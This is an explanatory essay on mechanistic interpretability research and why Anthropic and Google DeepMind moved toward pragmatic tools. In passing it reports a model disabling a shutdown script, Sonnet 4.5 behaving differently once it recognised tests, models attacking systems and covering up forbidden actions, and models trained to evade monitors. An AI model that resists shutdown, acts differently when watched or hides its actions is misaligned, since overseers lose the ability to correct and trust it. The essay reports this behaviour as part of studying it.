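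Even a neuron with a perfect label explains little by itself. The label "John" doesn't show how the model worked out that the question was about the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. They consider facts distributed but still readable. That may hold for a fact, where the neurons' contributions mostly support the same answer. An explanation of a long calculation would have to show how hundreds of readable contributions combine, and the neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues tested are for verb agreement and two-step recall rather than long calculations.

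Several of the objections collected in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* concern this gap. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the post was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change his view of interpretability as a whole. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

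*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), also a LessWrong post, raises another objection, about the texts researchers use. It points out that people want interpretability mainly for unfamiliar situations, where a model may do something nobody expected. A description that fits ordinary web text could fail there. The post proposes tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Haiku's attribution graphs failed a test of this kind when error nodes hid why the model refused a scrambled malware request. Neurons have no error nodes, but a strange prompt could still activate them in ways their descriptions don't cover.

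### Neurons without superposition, weights with it

Neuron polysemanticity and superposition are different, so evidence about one doesn't settle whether the other is present. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. In the simplest, a layer has no more features than neurons, and the feature directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual neurons. The reverse is also possible, because interpretable neurons can read from and write to a residual stream that represents more features than it has dimensions.

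Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, defends this second picture. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers may be able to read individual neurons but still have trouble reading the weights between them.

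The trouble comes from interference weights, which Ameisen and colleagues had already met when they looked for transcoder weights that hold for every prompt. Take three features that have to share two dimensions, with directions at 120° to each other, and suppose the network only needs to pass each feature on unchanged. The virtual weight from one feature to another is the overlap of their directions, which gives

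$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

where the task calls for 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If only the first feature is active, the result is $(1,-0.5,-0.5)$, and a ReLU step turns it into the right answer, $(1,0,0)$. If the first two are both active, the result is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, with each feature at half strength. The weights of −0.5 are either useless or harmful. They exist only because the features share space, and a researcher who read them as part of the algorithm would be misled.

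In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) put 100 features into a network's 20 dimensions and trained it twice from different random starts. The weights that the task needed were strongly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones could not separate them. In this informal note, they present their results as preliminary and write that avoiding interference weights was the main reason Anthropic studied attribution graphs. Anthropic thus gave up global explanation in its 2025 graphs largely because of this problem.

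### One layer, 331 million weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text, with 4 attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out the matrices to get about 331 million virtual weights, one for each connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

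Their clearest example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to complete with "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path from input to output, the largest weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only do harm. This path uses no learned dictionary, so the example doesn't depend on the transcoder or on whether neurons are clean.

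To sort the weights, they used two measures. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove a weight, so harmful weights have negative values. It is the more direct measure but far too expensive to compute for every weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

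where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit and $p$ the model's output probabilities. With invented numbers, suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of "utions" when the model gives that token a probability of 0.0001. Since the weight touches one logit, the variance is $p(1-p)a^2$, and its effectiveness on this prompt is about 0.0002. A weight that adds only 1 to "E", at a probability of 0.3, scores 0.105, about 500 times as much. The larger weight hardly matters because other paths have already made its token so unlikely.

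In the real model, sorting by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and raised "E" to second place. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but effectiveness couldn't separate helpful from harmful weights in the middle of the range. Size was sometimes informative too. The largest weights of one feature for Chinese text led to Chinese characters and punctuation, as expected.

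Reading the largest weights was misleading in a subtler way for a feature that fires on line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, suggesting that the feature depended on how far into the passage it was. But position also affected the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancelled. The important weights were negative and stopped the feature from firing on other kinds of white space.

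Turner and colleagues had hoped to strip out the interference and read what was left. They removed weights from the least effective upwards:

| Weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Performance suffered badly when only 1% of the weights were kept, roughly as many as the original model has. A sample suggested that almost half of all the weights helped at least slightly. About 2.4% of all the weights, or 8 million, would account for 90% of the total benefit, but that is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model might need far fewer connections if it were described in terms of, say, languages or parts of speech. For now, an account of a one-layer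 model that holds for every input needs millions of weights.

### Training for sparse weights

Researchers can train a model with very few nonzero weights instead of removing weights afterwards. Turner and colleagues describe how Gao and others in 2025 forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, then used a further procedure to learn which of the remaining parts the model needed for each task. A neuron with a handful of incoming weights is much easier to trace than one with thousands, and the resulting circuits were small enough to read. Sparser weights made models easier to interpret but less capable, though using larger models improved this tradeoff.

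These circuits are close to what Olah and colleagues meant in 2020, since their edges are the network's own weights. But the network was built to be interpretable, and existing models don't have such weights. Drori repeated the experiment and found that small, interpretable circuits could still be unfaithful to what the model computes, and warned against judging circuits only by their size and loss. Others have applied the idea to cross-layer transcoders, training them so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones.

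### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition keeps the trained model as it is and splits its weight matrices into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix as

$$W=\sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}+\Delta.$$

Each subcomponent $U_cV_c^{\top}$ measures how much of the pattern $V_c$ is in the input and writes that amount of $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't cover, and training keeps it small.

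The aim is for each token to need very few subcomponents. A second network predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token, and a penalty keeps these values low. If $g_c$ is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should not change the model's output. If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent has to stay.

The strictest requirement is that removing any combination of the unimportant subcomponents must preserve the output. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so an explanation that omits them looks perfect. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so the method must count both as important. An ordinary faithfulness score can miss such cancelling errors because it is measured with everything outside the circuit switched off at once.

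Because it is impossible to try every combination, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, 2025) tried random ones. The newer method, VPD, searches for the combinations that do the most damage and trains against those. Researchers had already used parameter decomposition to recover induction heads from a transformer trained on a toy induction task. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

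Bushnaq and colleagues report that the subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder features and split less into narrower versions of each other. The method works unmodified on attention layers, since these also consist of matrices, and the researchers used it to find single computations spread across several heads. They also built attribution graphs from the subcomponents and used what they learned to rewrite the part of the model that predicts emoticons. An edit that works as predicted passes the kind of test that the curve detectors passed in 2021, though the model here is far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

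VPD found fewer active MLP subcomponents than the model has MLP neurons. Linsefors, who contributed to that project, takes this as evidence against superposition among neurons, because MLPs with more mechanisms than neurons would be expected to yield more subcomponents than neurons. But the count might also be low because the penalty on importance led VPD to merge or drop rare mechanisms.

A sum of subcomponents may also be the wrong way to describe shared weights. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that must double two features, which it stores as opposite directions of a single dimension. One weight of 2 doubles both, so a parameter decomposition would probably report one mechanism, although the model has learned two. Subcomponents in successive layers interact through the residual stream, so their connections will also include interference.

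### Weights read by a language model

An AI model can now read a small network's weights in place of a person. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network and no tools, and Astra correctly identified the game the network played as Breakout. Astra also wrote the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch, and these networks beat ones that had trained for 100 million steps. The hand-set curve detectors, by contrast, were based on an explanation that people had worked out.

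Takehi and colleagues then used Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without any training. Astra found a fault in the weights that made the model's reasoning loop, and edited 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on an instruction-following test tripled. These edits are evidence that some weights in an ordinary language model can be understood well enough to repair. They are weaker evidence that people can understand those weights, because a repair can succeed even if Astra's explanation of it is incomplete.

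## What laboratories kept and dropped when they needed results

Astra's edits repaired a model that nobody had fully explained, and a company preparing to release a model often needs only the repair. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Anthropic's team, which had developed attribution graphs, announced a similar shift a year later.

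Decisions like these are weaker evidence than experiments. A team may drop a goal because it has come to think the goal is impossible, but also because the work would take too long or something else has become urgent. A decision is more informative if the team had hoped its tools would outperform simple alternatives, tested them, and found that they did worse.

### Google DeepMind's reasons

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from a Google DeepMind team, gave less priority to tools the team had spent years on. Its eight authors include Arthur Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, and Josh Engels, who led the study of dark matter. The team now wanted to work on whatever would most help things go well with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most things. It would measure progress on "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that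 stand in for problems the team expects with later ones.

The team wrote that it was disappointed by progress on reverse engineering, both its own and other people's. Dictionaries still had a large reconstruction error that showed no sign of going away. Ablation results are hard to interpret because models compensate for damage, as GPT-2 small does with its backup name movers. Models trained to be interpretable from the start were too expensive to build at the largest sizes. The team's methods could also no longer explain the behaviour that worried it. A model that acts as an agent writes long chains of reasoning and calls other programs, and each token it samples changes what comes next, but an attribution graph explains only one token.

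The team also considered timelines. It wanted research that would pay off within about ten years, and preferably within two to five in case AGI came early. It could not rule out that reverse engineering would succeed with more investment, and it called the ambitious programme one bet among several. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could accept all of the team's evidence and still choose to continue the programme.

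The team's account of its own mistakes is more useful for judging the science. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and for a long time it judged them by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In hindsight, it could not say what reducing the reconstruction error without eliminating it was supposed to make possible. It learned more from practical tests, including one in which simple probes detected harmful intent better than SAE features did. It kept SAEs for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether the model has information about a person or place. When researchers already know what question they want to answer, it recommends building a dataset and using a simpler method.

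In one of its examples, which used no model internals, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and was warned that the machine would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and concluded that two incompatible instructions had confused it. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied. After cases like this, the team no longer believed that white-box methods, which use a model's internals, are inherently more rigorous than black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs.

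In the post, the team also asks for a stronger justification before anyone starts another project on toy models or GPT-2 small, since findings there may be quirks that don't carry over. Most of the hand-built language-model circuits came from such models. This higher standard removes much of the reason to look for more such circuits, though it doesn't make the existing ones wrong.

### One pair of prompts

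The team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in situations where it could misbehave, and it never did. The model had become good at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations or subtracts one from them. The simplest way to get such a vector is from two prompts that differ in the property of interest. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, then

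$$v=h(\text{prompt that looks like a test})-h(\text{prompt that looks real}),\qquad h'=h-\alpha v.$$

Whatever the two prompts have in common cancels out in $v$, leaving the model's representation of being tested and anything else that differs between the prompts. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases with such a vector subtracted. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did not beat it, although people had built SAEs partly to find cleaner directions.

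The example is good evidence that researchers can do useful work inside a production model with very little understanding of it, but weaker evidence about the true rate of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind says that the vector only partly solved the problem, and that it is hard to tell reduced awareness of testing from side effects of the steering. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more, so the researchers had to judge which vector was having the effect they wanted.

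From the early work, the method needs only a loose version of the first claim in *Zoom In*, that a property can correspond to a direction. It does not use circuits.

### From the "MRI" to an 18-month horizon

Anthropic had been more optimistic for longer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the long-run goal as a "brain scan" for AI models. A laboratory would scan a finished model and have a high probability of finding any tendency to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. It would then train the model to correct the problems and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027.

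He was optimistic largely because of the recent circuit results. People had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, but he expected a model to contain millions and wanted to automate the search. He acknowledged that even a small model might have a billion or more concepts, and that dictionaries had found only a small fraction of them. He also feared that extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before interpretability tools were ready.

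*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced the change of course on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, a goal close to that of Olah and colleagues in 2020. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models think at other levels of abstraction.

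Most of Lindsey's reasons concern demand. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone had to find out why. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Reading its chain of thought may also become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the lesson of the Gemini shutdown case, where reading the chain of thought was enough.

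One reason has more to do with how well the science worked. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that do this translation, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Amodei's target for 2027 is therefore still unmet, with up to a year left. It may also be achievable without the older aim of a complete account. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), two outside critics of the field, pointed out in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that a real MRI scanner shows which areas of a brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. A scanner can still find a tumour without accounting for every cell. Anthropic could likewise drop the complete account and build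 something that deserves to be called an MRI, provided that it catches problems reliably. But Anthropic would then have no means of showing that the scan had missed nothing.

### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the most ambitious of the new tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA rebuilds activations, but it does so from ordinary prose instead of a list of features.

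1. A copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives a prompt with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes a description.
2. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

Anthropic explains the roundabout design by pointing out that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong directly. The quality of the reconstruction serves as a substitute. With $h$ for the activation, $\hat h$ for its reconstruction and $\bar h$ for the average activation, the score is

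$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Between a fifth and two fifths of the variance is therefore missing from the descriptions, so these tools have dark matter of their own.

The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the text preceding each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training began. A further penalty keeps the descriptions readable. A verbaliser may therefore have learned to guess what a passage was about and fill in plausible details. It sometimes invents details, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in a text that mentions a dynasty. The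 researchers found that such inventions usually fit the theme, and they trusted a claim more if it recurred over several neighbouring tokens.

They also tested whether the descriptions captured anything that affects the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about the carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had given Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the new lines made little sense. This extends the finding about planned rhymes to a second production model without using a transcoder, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 builds the whole line around the planned word.

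In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. People could check this hypothesis without trusting the NLA. It is harder to check whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. Such suspicion appeared in NLA descriptions more often on tests than on real conversations, and less often after the team had made a test more realistic. We would expect these trends if the descriptions were accurate, but they don't establish that any single description is correct.

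Activation oracles also answer in prose, but a person asks the question. *LatentQA* describes the basic method, which trains a language model on activations paired with questions and answers. For example, if an activation comes from a conversation with known instructions, researchers can ask about those instructions and know the right answer. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the method's main limit is that it can only learn from cases where people already know what an activation contains, which leaves out the interesting ones.

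The Jacobian lens is much simpler. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, here showing how small changes to an activation would change something later in the model. Averaging it over many token positions gives one linear map per layer, which converts an activation into a list of related tokens. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions have very noisy derivatives that spoil the average. Suppose that raising one number in the activation raises the score of "Texas" by 1 at four positions and lowers it by 9 at a fifth. The average is −1, so the lens would count that number as evidence against "Texas". An improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly discards the bad groups. It was better than the original at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

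All of these tools describe what is present at some point in a model, but they don't show which parts put it there or what later parts do with it, which are the questions circuits were meant to answer. NLAs and oracles also use a large language model as the translator, which raises again the worry Olah had in 2023 about relying on one AI system to audit another.

### What is left for circuits

Recent investigations still use circuits, mostly in a supporting role. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked each of their case studies with another method, in some cases attribution graphs. In 2025 researchers had used steering to check the graphs. By 2026 they were using the graphs to help check a verbaliser, a faster tool that sometimes describes things that aren't there. The combination is sensible because a graph fails differently, by leaving out whatever its dictionary can't represent.

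SAE features also contributed to the safety report on Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's June 2026 update, the team used contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant ones. Google DeepMind says that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has access to trained cross-layer transcoders. It objects to building elaborate methods before trying simpler ones.

Work on the connections themselves has also continued. A note in Anthropic's May 2026 update reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will be good for steering. In August, Turner and colleagues still described reading a network like a computer program as an ambitious hope. Lindsey's announcement shifted the team's main focus, but some people still work on the old programme.

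The rest of the field did not fully follow DeepMind and Anthropic. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on readable neurons. His interest makes it harder to read the decisions at DeepMind and Anthropic as the industry's settled judgement, though it isn't evidence of whether Cammarata is right.

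### The case against a complete account

Hendrycks and Hiscott had argued in May 2025 that the whole approach was a mistake. They compared AI models to the weather and to living things, which are complex systems with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with large-scale patterns.

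The storm analogy is a weaker objection than it looks. Researchers can record every weight in a network and rerun it with one weight changed, which nobody can do with the molecules in a storm. Biologists have also found mechanisms in many complex systems, including the cells that *Zoom In* took as its model. Researchers have to examine a network to learn whether it has a useful level of description between the single weight and the whole, and the curve detectors are one example of such a level.

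Their argument about size is harder to dismiss. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while people can hold only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could fully describe the model, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same work. This doesn't quite answer Olah, who had imagined an explanation as long as the Linux kernel, since programmers maintain software of that length without memorising it. But later evidence has not favoured him. Turner and colleagues pruned their account of a one-layer model with little loss of performance, and it was still over thirty times as large as the model.

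Hendrycks and Hiscott add that any summary short enough to use will omit rare cases, which is where risks tend to arise. The malware request in scrambled spelling, which ended up in error nodes, is an example. Their own proposal, representation engineering, finds directions for broad traits such as honesty and strengthens or weakens them. The objection applies just as much to this method, because a single direction leaves out even more than a circuit does.

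They also appeal to the field's record, whose returns they call roughly nonexistent. Some of their examples are strong, such as a study that found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in BERT, then a different pattern for the same neuron in another collection of text. They fairly describe the Chinchilla study as months of work for a partial explanation. But they also include saliency maps, the method Olah had wanted to distinguish from circuit analysis, and they omit curve detectors and induction heads.

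*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to H3 and BASED, two language models that use alternatives to the transformer's design. Those improvements made models more capable but had no obvious benefit for safety. The safety audit of Sonnet 4.5 later that year went much as Hendrycks and Hiscott would have predicted, because the auditors succeeded by using a direction across many neurons when nobody had worked out the mechanism.

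### The case for carrying on

Leo Gao responded to the turn to pragmatism in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team. He compares black-box experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout reveals little, and together they can suggest a wrong explanation. A debugger shows the program's whole state, which exposes several false assumptions at once. He expects a similar gain from interpretability when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for instance that a model is well-intentioned or that it is pretending to be.

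He also argues that future systems will differ from present ones, and that people can only tell whether a safety method will keep working if they know why it works. This criticism fairly applies to the steering vector for Sonnet 4.5, since nobody could say in advance whether the same method would work on the next model. DeepMind's answer is to keep testing on new models as they arrive. That works as long as failures are visible, but they might not be if a model hides its intentions well.

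Gao disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can test a feature's written explanation by simulation, as Goodfire has since done for neurons, and can test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has proposed, and he takes this as a sign that there is still room to measure progress. The zeros are also a fairly bleak summary of the results so far, and they mean that researchers have to compare methods on weaker tests, which bring the same problems as faithfulness scores.

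His main evidence of progress is the work on models trained with sparse weights. The heads in the indirect-object circuit have 64 channels each, over 1,600 in total. Gao's group could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and usually understood such a circuit within a day. The group also used a stricter test. It set everything outside the circuit to its average value over general training text, rather than over sentences of the same kind, so those averages could not supply the information that a name was due.

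This is an improvement in what a circuit can look like, but it comes from models built for the purpose. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is awkward and guesses that his group could extend the technique to existing models, perhaps one narrow behaviour at a time. His nearer goal is a fully interpretable model about the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers might learn from it how to build the next one.

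For readers of the post, the central question was what full understanding would have to guarantee. One supporter argued that every pragmatic tool has a limit, because developers who select or train models to satisfy a monitor encourage models that evade it. Knowledge of the mechanism might let developers correct the cause instead, and might be harder to evade. A sceptic replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a reliable answer to one question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would overturn it. The sceptic had become less hopeful about settling for good approximate arguments because of self-repair and heads that work against the right answer, both known from the indirect-object circuit.

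The sceptic saw little reason to call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic interpretability if its defenders settled for approximate arguments. The remaining disagreement would be over how to judge a circuit. Gao would measure how much of the model's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is replaced by its average value, while DeepMind would ask whether the circuit helped with a task on which simpler methods had failed.
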